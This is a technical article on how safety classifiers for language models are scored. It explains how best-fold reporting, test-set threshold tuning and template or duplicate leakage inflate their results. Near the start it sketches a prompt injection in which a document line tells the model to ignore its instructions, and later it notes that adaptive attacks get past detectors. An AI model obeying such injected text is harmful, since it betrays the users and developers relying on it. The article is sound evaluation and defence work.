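# How fold selection, threshold tuning and data leakage inflate the reported performance of safety classifiers

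## How a safety classifier is scored

A safety classifier is a model that labels text going into or coming out of a large language model (LLM) as harmful or benign. Developers use one to screen a chatbot's inputs, outputs or both, and block or review whatever it flags. Papers that introduce safety classifiers usually give a headline score, which is often close to perfect. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) points out that near-perfect scores are normal for detectors of malicious prompts when the test prompts come from the same datasets as the training prompts. The value of a score depends on how the researchers computed it and what they want it to prove.

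Guard models, the broadest kind of safety classifier, check text against a list of harm categories such as violence, hate speech and self-harm. *Exstill* (2026) separates the two tasks that most guards perform: classifying the user's message (prompt classification) and classifying the assistant's reply given that message (response classification). *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for models that write out their reasoning before they answer, also tests guards on that reasoning.

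Jailbreak detectors more narrowly target prompts that try to get a model past its safety training, for instance through role-play or a fictional frame. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the detectors that Anthropic built for its Claude models. These check each reply together with its prompt, because a disguised answer can look harmless on its own.

Prompt-injection attacks have a different victim. Suppose a company builds a tool that asks an LLM to summarize whatever document a user supplies, and someone hides a line in the document telling the model to ignore its instructions and do something else. The user has not attacked anyone, and the content of the injected task may be harmless. Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025), in *PromptShield*, therefore label a toxic request with no injection as benign and leave it to other filters. The same prompt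 can be an attack in one test set and a benign example in another, so for scoring, an attack means any input that the classifier should flag.

### From a score to a decision

Nearly all of these classifiers compute a score and then convert it to a label. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe this step for probes, small classifiers that Google DeepMind trained on Gemini's internal activations. The probe gives each prompt a score between 0 and 1, and the system flags the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold τ. A guard that is itself an LLM answers in words, so getting a score takes an extra step. In guards built like Meta's Llama Guard, the first word of the answer is either "safe" or "unsafe", and the usual score is the probability that the model assigns to that word (*TWGuard*, 2026).

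Many papers leave the threshold at 0.5. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) does so for every model it compares, on the grounds that the best threshold depends on the ratio of harmful to benign inputs, which deployers often do not know. This default is convenient but arbitrary. When Jacob and colleagues ran Meta's PromptGuard on their own benchmark at 0.5, it caught 22.8% of the injections and wrongly flagged 2.9% of the benign inputs. Raising the threshold to 0.99988 lowered the false positive rate to about 1% and the detection rate to 12.8%. Each such pair of rates is an operating point, and a classifier has one for each useful threshold.

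Choosing a threshold requires deciding how much each kind of error matters. Kramár and colleagues picked the threshold that minimized a weighted error, with a weight of 50 on false alarms in ordinary traffic, 5 on missed attacks, and 2 on false alarms for benign cybersecurity questions that resemble attacks. A developer with other priorities would deploy the same probe at a different threshold and get different error rates.

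### Counting the errors

Once the threshold is fixed, every test input falls into one of four cells, which together form the confusion matrix. A flagged attack is a true positive (TP) and a missed attack is a false negative (FN). A flagged benign input is a false positive (FP), and a benign input that passes is a true negative (TN). The common metrics are ratios of these counts:

- True-positive rate (TPR), also called recall or detection rate: TP / (TP + FN), the share of attacks that the classifier flags.
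- False-positive rate (FPR): FP / (FP + TN), the share of benign inputs that it flags.
- Precision: TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged inputs that really are attacks.
- F1: the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which simplifies to 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).
- Accuracy: (TP + TN) divided by the number of inputs.

TPR is measured only on attacks and FPR only on benign inputs, so neither depends on the share of attacks in the test set. Precision, F1 and accuracy do, because they combine results from both groups. Suppose a detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% is run on three collections of prompts that differ only in their share of attacks.

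| | 100 attacks in 1,000 | 500 attacks in 1,000 | 1,000 attacks in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 90 | 450 | 900 |
| False negatives | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| False positives | 45 | 25 | 49,950 |
| True negatives | 855 | 475 | 949,050 |
| Precision | 0.667 | 0.947 | 0.018 |
| F1 | 0.766 | 0.923 | 0.035 |
| Accuracy | 0.945 | 0.925 | 0.950 |

The detector is the same in every column. Its F1 is about 0.92 on a balanced set and about 0.77 when a tenth of the prompts are attacks. When attacks are one in a thousand, F1 falls close to zero because false alarms outnumber true ones by 55 to 1. Accuracy barely changes, but it is also misleading, because a program that never flagged anything would score 0.999 in the last column. Jacob and colleagues call this the base-rate problem and argue that only a very low FPR is tolerable in deployment, because benign traffic far outweighs attacks.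 Balanced test sets, which are common in this field, hide the problem.

The dependence is easy to write down. If p is the share of attacks, then

F1 = 2p·TPR / (p·(1 + TPR) + (1 − p)·FPR).

A classifier that flags every input has a TPR and FPR of 1, so the formula reduces to 2p / (1 + p), which is 0.667 on a balanced set. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that if a classifier gives every input the same score, flagging everything maximizes its expected F1, whatever the share of attacks. An F1 of 0.70 on a balanced test is therefore only slightly better than the score from flagging everything.

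Some published results fall below this floor. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026, *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*) tested 14 guard models on 79,331 prompts, of which 54.7% were unsafe. Flagging every prompt would give an F1 of 0.707. Eight of the 14 models scored lower, and the best reached 0.761. They rank the models by recall because they consider missed harm worse than a false alarm, but a program that flags everything would come first on that ranking. Qwen Guard ranked first with a recall of 84%, but it also flagged about 46% of the safe prompts, according to the study's confusion matrix. Some of those prompts may be mislabeled, because all the safe prompts come from one dataset that was sorted using an automatic toxicity score with a cut-off of 0.5.

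Harsh and colleagues also moved that cut-off, which shows how much F1 depends on the test set. At 0.3, 90.6% of the prompts count as unsafe and Qwen Guard's F1 is 0.819. At 0.7, only 24.5% do and its F1 is 0.494, even though the guard's outputs are identical. The higher F1 is the less impressive one, because flagging every prompt would score 0.951 at the first cut-off and 0.394 at the second.

Two safety classifiers with similar F1 scores on the same test set can still differ in a way that matters to users. In *Exstill*, Polyglot-DC2-Guard scored within one F1 point of Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B, the strongest model in the paper's tests. But on a separate false-alarm measure, Polyglot-DC2-Guard flagged 9.8% of the items, less than half the rate of Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B.

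### Measures that do not depend on one threshold

Many papers avoid choosing a threshold by reporting AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots TPR against FPR at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random benign input, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 means that every attack scores higher than every benign input.

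Suppose three attacks score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and four benign prompts score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Of the twelve pairs of one attack and one benign prompt, only one is in the wrong order (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 11/12, or 0.917. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) proves that AUROC also equals 1 minus the average FPR when each attack's score is used in turn as the threshold. Here the FPRs are 0, 0 and 1/4, which average to 1/12. Neither calculation uses the share of prompts that are attacks, but that share does affect a related measure, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which some guard papers prefer.

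AUROC averages over the whole curve, including thresholds that no one would deploy. Jacob and colleagues avoid this weakness by fixing the FPR at a level a provider might accept and reporting the TPR there. Their results for five detectors on the same evaluation data include the following.

| Detector | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 0.874 | 12.8% | 9.4% |
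| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 6.6% |
| PromptShield (DeBERTa) | 0.976 | 43.2% | 31.5% |
| PromptShield (FLAN-T5-base) | 0.971 | 70.7% | 34.7% |
| PromptShield (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.998 | 94.8% | 65.3% |

AUROC is not a reliable guide to how many attacks a detector catches at a low false positive rate (FPR). InjecGuard has a lower AUROC than PromptGuard but detects more attacks at 1% FPR, while PromptGuard detects more at 0.1%. Two versions of Jacob and colleagues' detector differ by only 0.005 in AUROC but by 27 percentage points in detection rate at 1% FPR. Their best model has an AUROC of 0.998 and still misses a third of attacks at 0.1% FPR.

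TPR at a fixed FPR is the most useful of these numbers for anyone deciding whether to deploy a detector, but it is fragile. On 10,000 benign prompts, an FPR of 0.1% is only ten false alarms, so a few mislabeled examples can shift the threshold noticeably. The result also depends on which data is used to set the threshold. Jacob and colleagues used the evaluation data, and say in their paper that they should have used the validation data.

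### Which data does which job

A sound evaluation uses separate data for each step. Developers fit the model on training data, choose between candidate models or settings on validation data, set the threshold on calibration data, and compute the reported score on test data. Raschka (2018), in *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning*, stresses that the test data should be used only once. Each time a developer changes something in response to the test result, information about the test set passes into the model, and the final estimate tends to be too high.

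In practice, one set may serve two of these purposes. Kramár and colleagues used their validation data both to choose the best of 100 training runs and to set the threshold. They kept the test prompts separate and made them deliberately different, with ordinary traffic unrelated to coding in the validation set and ordinary traffic entirely about coding in the test set. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated their thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

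Setting data aside is expensive when there is little of it, and a single split can be lucky. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) gives this as the reason for preferring k-fold cross-validation, which rotates the roles. With 1,000 prompts and k = 5, it runs as follows:

1. Shuffle the prompts and divide them into five folds of 200, preferably with the same share of attacks in each.
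2. Set the first fold aside and train a model on the other 800 prompts.
3. Score that model on the 200 prompts it has not seen.
4. Repeat with each of the other folds set aside in turn, training a new model every time.
5. Report the average of the five scores.

Every prompt serves as test data exactly once. The procedure yields five models, but the developer releases a different one, usually trained on all 1,000 prompts. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved for ordinary linear regression that cross-validation estimates the average error of models trained on other samples from the same population better than it estimates the error of the particular model in hand. The theory assumes that the prompts are independent draws from one distribution, but prompts that share a template or are near-duplicates are not independent.

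If the developer also uses the five scores to choose settings, the folds become validation data. The developer then needs prompts that were not used in that choice to get an unbiased estimate of performance.

### What a score is evidence for

Three reporting choices can raise a classifier's published score above what it would get on new data. Authors can report their best fold or training run instead of the average. They can set the threshold on the same data they use for scoring. They can also let test prompts share text, templates or sources with training prompts, so that the classifier has in effect seen part of the test.

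Whether the result is inflated depends on the claim it is used to support. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) examines research that uses a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim, and the same reasoning applies to detectors. A cross-validated AUROC of 0.99 may be correct for new prompts from the sources in the training data. That may be all a company needs if it filters one stable stream of inputs and trains on a sample of that stream.

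Testing whether the detector also works on prompts from new sources requires a different split, although most readers take such a score to mean that it does. Fomin assembled 18 datasets and used leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) evaluation, which trains on all datasets but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. His scores were lower than under ordinary cross-validation, where features that identify a prompt's dataset can help a classifier. Part of such a drop may come from source shift, a real difference in the prompts between sources, which would lower scores even if the original evaluation had no leakage.

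A benchmark score doesn't establish how a classifier will perform on live traffic, which has a different mixture of topics and far fewer attacks. Cunningham and colleagues measured refusal rates on live traffic directly. Two systems that they had calibrated to refuse 0.1% of WildChat refused 0.073% and 0.038% of production traffic. The calibration set overstated the refusal rate for these systems, but it could understate it for another detector. Refusal rates also don't show how many real attacks got through, because nobody has labels for all the traffic.

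None of the scores above measures a fourth claim, that a classifier resists attackers who adapt to it. The attacks in a test set are already written, while an adaptive attacker rewrites a prompt until it passes. Fomin treats this resistance as a separate axis of evaluation and cites Nasr and colleagues, who in 2025 used adaptive attacks to get past twelve recent defenses. Kramár and colleagues' best probes performed about as well on the test data as LLM classifiers that need much more compute, but the team reports that its techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks.

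## The statistics of reporting the best fold, run or threshold

Publishing the best of several results or tuning the threshold on the test data can raise a score even if no test prompt resembles a training prompt. Both practices select for luck as well as quality, and we can use fairly simple statistics to predict how much luck adds to the score.

### The best of K results

Suppose a classifier's K results are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The highest result is below x only if all K are below x, which has probability Φ((x − μ)/σ)^K, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The expected value of the highest result is therefore

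E[best] = μ + c·σ, where c = K ∫ z·φ(z)·Φ(z)^(K−1) dz

and φ is the normal density. The multiplier c depends only on K. It is about 1.16 for K = 5, 1.54 for K = 10 and 2.25 for K = 50.

If a classifier is right with probability p on each of n independent test prompts, the standard deviation of its measured accuracy is σ = √(p(1 − p)/n). At a true accuracy of 0.90, σ is 0.030 for 100 prompts and 0.0067 for 2,000.

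| Results to choose from | Multiplier c | Expected best, 100 prompts each | Expected best, 2,000 prompts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.917 | 0.904 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.935 | 0.908 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.946 | 0.910 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 0.967 | 0.915 |

Reporting the best of five folds of 100 prompts raises an accuracy of 0.90 to about 0.935, which cuts the reported error rate by about a third. With folds of 2,000 prompts, the gain is less than one point. Fold size matters more than the number of tries. Going from 5 results to 50 roughly doubles the gain, while going from 100 prompts per fold to 2,000 divides it by 4.5. The normal approximation slightly overestimates the gain for small folds because accuracy cannot exceed 1.

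The same multiplier applies to other measures, each with its own σ. In a balanced fold of 100 prompts, the detection rate is computed from only 50 attacks. If the true rate is 0.90, its σ is 0.042, and reporting the best of five folds inflates the detection rate by nearly five percentage points.

If a classifier's true accuracy is just below 100% and the folds are small, its best fold will usually have a perfect score. For example, a classifier with a true accuracy of 99% has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of getting every prompt right in a fold of 100, and a 90% chance of doing so in at least one of five such folds.

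Reporting the best of several estimates almost certainly overstates performance. *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection* (Varma and Simon, 2006) points out that if each of K estimates is as likely to be too good as too bad, the best one is too good with probability 1 − (1/2)^K. For five independent estimates, that probability is 97%.

### Why folds are correlated

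Folds from one cross-validation are not independent. In five-fold cross-validation on 1,000 prompts, each model trains on 800, and any two models share 600 training prompts. Each test fold is also training data for the other four models. A batch of odd prompts can therefore affect all five scores.

Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, derived the consequences for the average. With n prompts in folds of m, the variance of the cross-validated error is

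Var = v/n + ω·(m − 1)/n + γ·(n − m)/n.

Here v is the variance of the error on a single prompt, ω is the covariance between errors on two prompts in the same fold, and γ is the covariance between errors on prompts in different folds. The same-fold covariance arises because one model makes both predictions, and the covariance across folds arises because the models' training sets overlap.

Tiny covariances matter because there are so many pairs of prompts. For 1,000 prompts in five folds, the formula becomes 0.001v + 0.199ω + 0.8γ. If ω and γ are each one thousandth of v, they double the variance of the average.

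In this example the correlation ρ between two fold scores is about 0.17, so part of the luck is common to all folds. This shared luck doesn't help one fold beat the others, so the expected lead of the best fold is multiplied by √(1 − ρ) and falls from 1.16 to 1.06 standard deviations. But the shared luck doesn't cancel when researchers average the folds, and it doesn't show up in the spread between them. An error bar computed from that spread would be too narrow by a factor of 1.4.

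No formula can correct the error bar in general. An unbiased estimate would have to weight the products of prompt errors by 1/n, (m − 1)/n and (n − m)/n to match the three terms above. These weights sum to 1, but the unknown average error cancels out only if they sum to 0. Bengio and Grandvalet add that repeating cross-validation with new random splits does not help, because the repetitions reuse the same data.

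The size of the problem depends on how stable the learning method is. In an experiment using linear regression with 30 input features and ten folds, nearly all the variance came from the single-prompt term when the samples were large and well-behaved. When the data contained outliers, the covariance across folds contributed about as much as the single-prompt term, even with 20 examples per parameter. A narrow "± 0.01 over five folds" in a detector paper is therefore weak evidence that the score is precise, especially if the detector changes a lot from one training sample to another.

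### Fold, seed, checkpoint and setting

Researchers can pick the best of several folds, random seeds, checkpoints or hyperparameter settings. The share of the winner's lead that would remain on new data differs among these choices. If the candidates' true performance has variance T and independent test noise adds variance N, that share is T/(T + N) on average.

In five-fold cross-validation, almost none of the difference between fold scores reflects model quality. All five models are trained with the same recipe on nearly the same data, so their scores differ mainly because each is tested on different prompts. Choosing the best fold therefore mostly means choosing the easiest test set. If the developer then trains the released model on all the data, users don't receive the model that earned the best score.

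Seeds set the random elements of training, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. Researchers normally score all seeds on the same test prompts, so an easy test raises every score equally and can't explain why one seed scores best. Models trained with different seeds differ in quality, and if a developer releases the best one, its users get whatever part of its lead is real. But readers of a paper about a method usually expect the score to reflect what they would get by training the same detector themselves, and the best seed's score overstates that. Retraining a published detector with new seeds directly measures the size of the overstatement.

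Checkpoints are snapshots of one model at successive points in training. Neighboring snapshots behave almost identically, so choosing the best of 50 inflates the score by chance much less than choosing the best of 50 independent runs. But if the developer uses test scores to decide when to stop training, the test set has become validation data.

Hyperparameters are the settings that training does not learn, such as the learning rate or the strength of regularization. The true differences between settings can be large, so developers have to choose among them, but the search can also fit the quirks of the data used for scoring. *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) showed that this can lead to a worse model as well as an inflated score. The paper compared two versions of one classifier on 13 standard datasets.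 The simple version applied a single scale to all input features, and the flexible version had a separate tunable scale for each. The flexible version includes the simple one as a special case, so with perfect tuning it could never do worse, yet it was significantly better on only one dataset. On a heart-disease dataset with 170 training examples, the flexible version had a better cross-validated selection score but a test error of 22.8%, against 16.7% for the simple version.

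### Nested cross-validation

Researchers often tune a classifier by cross-validation and then report the winning setting's cross-validated score. Varma and Simon tested this practice on at least 1,000 generated datasets, each with 40 samples in two equal classes and 6,000 random features unrelated to the class, so any classifier's true error was 50%. When they tuned one simple type of classifier on each dataset, the winning setting's cross-validated error averaged 37.8% and was below 30% in 18.5% of the datasets. For a support vector machine, the average was 41.7%. Both classifiers were wrong half the time on 20,000 fresh samples.

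The remedy is to treat tuning as part of training and repeat it inside every fold. For 1,000 prompts and 20 candidate settings, nested cross-validation runs as follows:

1. Divide the prompts into five outer folds of 200 and set one aside.
2. Divide the other 800 into five inner folds of 160, and use ordinary cross-validation on these to score all 20 settings.
3. Train a model with the winning setting on all 800 prompts and score it on the 200 outer prompts.
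4. Repeat for the other outer folds, choosing the setting afresh each time.
5. Report the average of the five outer scores.

The selected settings may differ between outer folds. This is fine because the procedure estimates the performance of the whole recipe, including the tuning, rather than that of one setting. To build the model for release, the developer runs the tuning step once more on all 1,000 prompts. Every choice that depends on labels, including the seed, checkpoint and threshold, belongs in the inner loop.

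In Varma and Simon's simulations, nested cross-validation removed the optimism but overestimated the error. On pure noise, where the true error is 50%, it gave an average error of 54.2% for the simple classifier. On data with a real signal, it gave 35.3% for the support vector machine, against a true error of 32.0%. Varma and Simon attribute the overestimates to training on 39 samples instead of 40, but that cannot explain the result on noise, where more data doesn't help. A more likely cause is that leaving one sample out of two equal classes puts that sample's class in the minority in the training data, which biases the classifier toward the other class.

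Few safety classifiers are trained on data as extreme as 40 samples with 6,000 features. Cawley and Talbot's experiments are a better guide, since they used datasets with 140 to 1,300 training examples and a classifier with only two settings to tune. They compared tuning once on all the data with tuning separately in each fold. Tuning once gave a lower error on all 13 datasets, by 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points. For detectors evaluated on thousands of examples, the effect of tuning a few settings should be at the lower end of that range, though rival detectors often differ by no more than that.

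The bias also raises some classifiers' scores more than others. Cawley and Talbot examined a popular shortcut, which is to tune on only the first five training samples and use the median settings for all the rest. When they applied it to just one of three classifiers with nearly equal performance, that classifier scored significantly better than the other two. The shortcut raised scores most when the tuning method was least reliable, because it hid the damage done by bad tuning. Researchers can therefore pick the wrong winner even if they acknowledge that all the scores are somewhat optimistic.

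Nested cross-validation with five outer folds, five inner folds and 20 settings requires 505 training runs, plus 101 for the released model. That is easy for a small probe but impractical for a guard that is itself a large language model. With plenty of data, a separate test set left untouched until the end serves the same purpose and requires only one evaluation. Neither method helps if related prompts appear on both sides of the split.

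### Two parts of the gain from tuning a threshold

Choosing a threshold on the test data is another search for the best result, with the thresholds as candidates. Let Ŝ(t) be the score measured on the test set at threshold t, and S(t) the score on an unlimited supply of prompts from the same source. Let t₁ be the threshold that maximizes the measured score, and t₀ a threshold that the developer fixed earlier on calibration data. The advantage of tuning on the test set is

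Ŝ(t₁) − S(t₀) = [Ŝ(t₁) − S(t₁)] + [S(t₁) − S(t₀)].

The term Ŝ(t₁) − S(t₁) is optimism, the part of the score that comes from fitting sampling noise, and it shrinks as the test set grows. The term S(t₁) − S(t₀) is the transfer loss, the drop in score from using a threshold set elsewhere. A larger test set does not reduce this loss, and tuning the threshold on every test set hides it.

A simple model shows how much threshold tuning can inflate reported performance. Suppose scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with a mean of 0 for benign prompts and 2 for attacks. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on attacks and on benign prompts, is highest at a threshold of 1, where the TPR is 84% and the FPR is 16%. A standard large-sample approximation puts the optimism from tuning at about 2.4 points with 100 prompts of each kind, 0.5 points with 1,000 and 0.1 points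 with 10,000. Sampling noise is therefore a minor problem when there is only one threshold to tune and the test set is large.

Suppose that every score, benign or malicious, is 0.5 higher on a new source. The order of the scores is the same, so AUROC stays at 0.92. But at the old threshold of 1, the FPR rises from 16% to 31%, while the TPR rises from 84% to 93%. Balanced accuracy falls by 2.9 points, regardless of how many prompts the test contains. F1 on a balanced test barely changes, from 0.84 to 0.83, although the detector now stops nearly twice as many innocent users. If the researchers tune the threshold again on the new source, they get 1.5 and the original error rates, so their results table shows no loss.

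The shift raises the false positive rate proportionally more at stricter thresholds. In this model, a threshold that flags 1% of benign prompts before the shift flags 3.4% after it, and one that flags 0.1% rises to about 0.5%.

Real detectors can shift by much more than that. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) built detectors that learn only from safe examples and flag unusual activations inside a language model. They set one detector's threshold to give a 5% false positive rate (FPR) on familiar safe data, then applied it to two benign datasets absent from training, one of sentence-completion questions and one of ordinary requests for help. Across six language models, the FPR on the new data ranged from 12% to 92%. This is probably close to a worst case, because a detector that flags unusual inputs will tend to flag harmless inputs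 that are new to it. When they added the new benign data to the test, AUROC was between 0.27 and 0.75, so the threshold was not the only problem, and the detector had also partly lost the ability to rank attacks above benign inputs.

Their analysis also shows why a threshold can fail to transfer even when no individual score changes. The detector sorts inputs into clusters of similar content. For one model, a single threshold with an overall FPR of 5% flagged none of the safe examples in 71 of 98 clusters and more than half in 7 others. The overall FPR is an average over kinds of traffic, so it will be higher in a deployment that receives more of the kinds the detector often flags wrongly. Recalibrating the scores in each cluster, using 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new benign data, reduced this detector's FPR on the new benign datasets to at most 4.1%. A deployer would need labeled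 examples of its own traffic to do the same.

### How many benign prompts a threshold needs

A provider that tolerates a fixed FPR q sets the threshold from benign prompts alone. The usual rule is to pick the lowest threshold that flags at most a share q of the m calibration prompts. If q is 1% and m is 200, the rule allows two false positives, so the threshold is the third-highest benign score. The exact values of the 197 lower scores don't affect it.

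If the scores are continuous and the prompts are independent draws from future traffic, the true FPR of this threshold follows a beta distribution with parameters 3 and 198. Its mean is 3/201, or 1.5%, and it lies between 0.4% and 3.1% with 90% probability. In the normal model above, the detection rates at those two FPRs would be 26% and 55%. One detector can therefore appear to have twice the detection rate of another at "1% FPR" because of chance variation in the scores of two or three benign prompts.

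The mean is above 1% because the rule selects the most permissive threshold that passes. A threshold whose true FPR is slightly over the limit can pass if the sample happens to contain few high-scoring benign prompts. With 200 prompts, the chosen threshold exceeds the 1% limit on new data 68% of the time. With 10,000 prompts, it still exceeds the limit slightly more than half the time, but by much less, because its true FPR is usually between 0.8% and 1.2%.

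The developer can correct for this by allowing only one false alarm among the 200 prompts, which brings the average true FPR to 1%. To be 95% sure that the true FPR is at most 1%, the developer needs at least 299 benign prompts and a threshold that flags none of them. A limit of 0.1% requires about ten times as many prompts.

A more general guarantee comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds the largest gap between the measured and the true distribution of scores. Chen and colleagues apply it to this problem and show that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

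true FPR ≤ q + √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)).

At 95% confidence and a budget of 1%, the bound is 10.6% for 200 prompts and 2.4% for 10,000. Reducing the margin above the budget to 0.1 percentage points takes about 1.8 million prompts. The bound is loose because it covers every possible threshold at once, including those in the middle of the distribution, where the sampling error is largest. This is useful if the developer tried many thresholds on the same sample before choosing one. For a threshold set by a fixed rule, the beta distribution gives a much tighter bound.

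Both calculations assume that calibration prompts and future traffic come from the same source, so they account for sampling error but not for the added error when the source changes. Neither bounds the share of attacks that the detector misses. If the same benign prompts are used to set the threshold and to report results, the reported FPR is at or just under the limit by construction, so it doesn't measure how the detector performs on new prompts.

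The same problem arises whenever researchers choose a threshold that just satisfies a limit. In *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a rule that decides whether a small language model should answer a math problem once or take a vote over five sampled answers. They chose the threshold that avoided the most votes while keeping at least 98% of the accuracy of always voting, and measured the retained accuracy on the same 400 problems. The four models retained 98.1% to 98.8%, barely above the limit, and the lower bounds of the 95% intervals were between 76% and 86%. They acknowledge that the limit is "the least favourable point for a reused estimate". The intervals also leave out the effect of selecting the threshold, because they kept it fixed while resampling the problems.

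### Thresholds that maximize F1

Researchers who tune a threshold often choose the one that maximizes F1. Lipton and colleagues proved that if the scores are calibrated probabilities, so that 30% of the prompts with a score of 0.3 are attacks, the best threshold is half the highest F1 the classifier can reach.

F1 equals 2TP divided by the sum of the number of attacks and the number of flagged prompts. Flagging one more prompt, with probability s of being an attack, adds 2s to the expected numerator and 1 to the denominator. This raises the current F1, F, only if 2s is greater than F, so the developer should flag every prompt with s above F/2. F1 cannot exceed 1, so the best threshold for calibrated scores is never above 0.5. Researchers who tune their own detector for F1 and leave its rivals at the default of 0.5 give their detector an advantage, even if the test set is so large that optimism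 is negligible.

Many detectors' scores are not calibrated, but the general version of the theorem works for any score. Its rule flags a prompt if the ratio of attacks to benign prompts with that score in the data is at least TP/(TP + FP + FN), computed at the best threshold.

In both versions, the right decision about one prompt depends on all the others. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a large batch in which nearly every item has a probability of 0.5. The best F1 is then about 2/3, so an item needs a probability above 1/3 to be labelled positive. An item with a probability of 0.1 would be labelled negative in that batch, but positive in a batch where it had the highest probability.

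Thresholds also fail to transfer for a second reason: the best threshold depends on the share of attacks, even if the scores don't shift. In the normal model above, the best F1 on a balanced test is 0.84, at a threshold of 0.84 and an FPR of 20%. If attacks are 1% of the traffic, the best threshold is about 2.5, with an FPR of 0.7% and an F1 of 0.32. A developer who keeps the threshold from the balanced test gets an F1 of 0.08. A threshold tuned for F1 on a balanced benchmark would therefore flag far too many benign inputs in ordinary traffic.

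F1 is also unusually easy to overfit when attacks are rare. Lipton and colleagues call this a winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who overestimated the prize. Their example is again the uninformative classifier, for which the best threshold flags everything. But if the top-scoring item happens to be an attack, a threshold that flags only that item gets a higher F1 on any sample smaller than about (1 − b)/b² items, where b is the share of attacks. That limit is 9,900 items when 1% are attacks and almost a million when 0.1% are. Below it, the chance of choosing the wrong threshold does not fall as the sample grows, whereas for accuracy it falls exponentially.

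In simulations with a million items per run, the selected threshold flipped from flagging almost everything to flagging almost nothing as attacks became rarer. The threshold should be less erratic for a detector with real signal, but a test set with realistic traffic may contain so few attacks that a handful determine the F1-optimal threshold.

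## How training prompts leak into test sets

The estimates in the previous section assume that test prompts are unrelated to training prompts. In public attack collections, many prompts are copies or variants of each other, and a random split puts these related prompts in both the training and test sets. A classifier can then score well by recognizing test prompts that match or resemble its training prompts. This raises the score in every fold, so averaging over folds doesn't remove the inflation.

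### From exact copies to related datasets

In the simplest form of leakage, the test set contains exact copies of training prompts. *JailBreakV* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces JailBreakV-28K, a benchmark for models that accept both images and text. It pairs each of 5,000 jailbreak texts with four different images to make 20,000 test cases. A developer who trains a text-only detector on those cases discards the images, which leaves four copies of every text.

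AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests that many jailbreak studies use, contains many near-duplicates, which differ by a few words. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023) counted 24 requests that are slight variations on asking how to build a bomb. The repetition probably comes from how the set was made. According to *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which introduced AdvBench, the researchers wrote 50 requests by hand, then repeatedly showed a language model five of them and asked for ten more.

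Leakage is harder to spot when prompts share a template but not a request. Many jailbreaks consist of a reusable template, such as a long role-play scenario, with a slot for the harmful request. If a template appears with one request in the training set and another in the test set, a detector can flag the test prompt by recognizing the template alone. That is useful against attackers who reuse the template, but it doesn't show that the detector would catch a new template.

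One request can also appear in many templates. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) describes a training set for safety classifiers in which 5,406 source prompts became 537,477 rows, about 99 per prompt, because the researchers ran each prompt through several attack techniques and target models. If a developer split those rows at random, almost every request in the test set would also be in the training set.

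Leakage between datasets is the least visible form. Researchers often build a new dataset partly from older ones, so two datasets with different names can contain the same requests.

Source shift can lower a classifier's score even when no training prompts have leaked into the test set. A new source usually has new templates and a new style, so a drop in score on that source is not enough to determine how much of the original score came from leakage.

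If a guard is built on a pretrained language model, the model's pretraining data may also include the benchmark. Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *GATE AI*, consider this almost certain for widely indexed sets of prompt injections such as deepset's and BIPIA. Changing the split cannot fix this, because the pretraining data includes the prompts in every fold. Goehausen and Sousa propose testing on attack patterns that appeared after the base model's training cutoff.

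Researchers can measure this overlap if they have the pretraining data. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) checked a safety corpus used late in pretraining against three sets of harmful test prompts. The corpus overlapped with 196 of 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails, 185 of them exact matches, but only 2 of AdvBench's 520 prompts and 3 of XSTest's 200 unsafe prompts. Contamination can therefore differ greatly between benchmarks, even for the same model.

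### Why random splitting fails with templates

Suppose a template appears in m prompts and the developer holds out a random 20% of all prompts. A test prompt's template is absent from training only if the other m − 1 prompts that use it are also in the test set. In a large collection, the chance of that is about 0.2^(m−1). The chance is the same in five-fold cross-validation, because the other m − 1 prompts would all have to fall in the same fold as the test prompt.

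| Prompts per template | Chance that a test prompt's template is new, 20% held out | Same, 50% held out |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 50% |
| 3 | 4% | 25% |
| 5 | 0.16% | 6.25% |
| 10 | 0.00005% | 0.2% |

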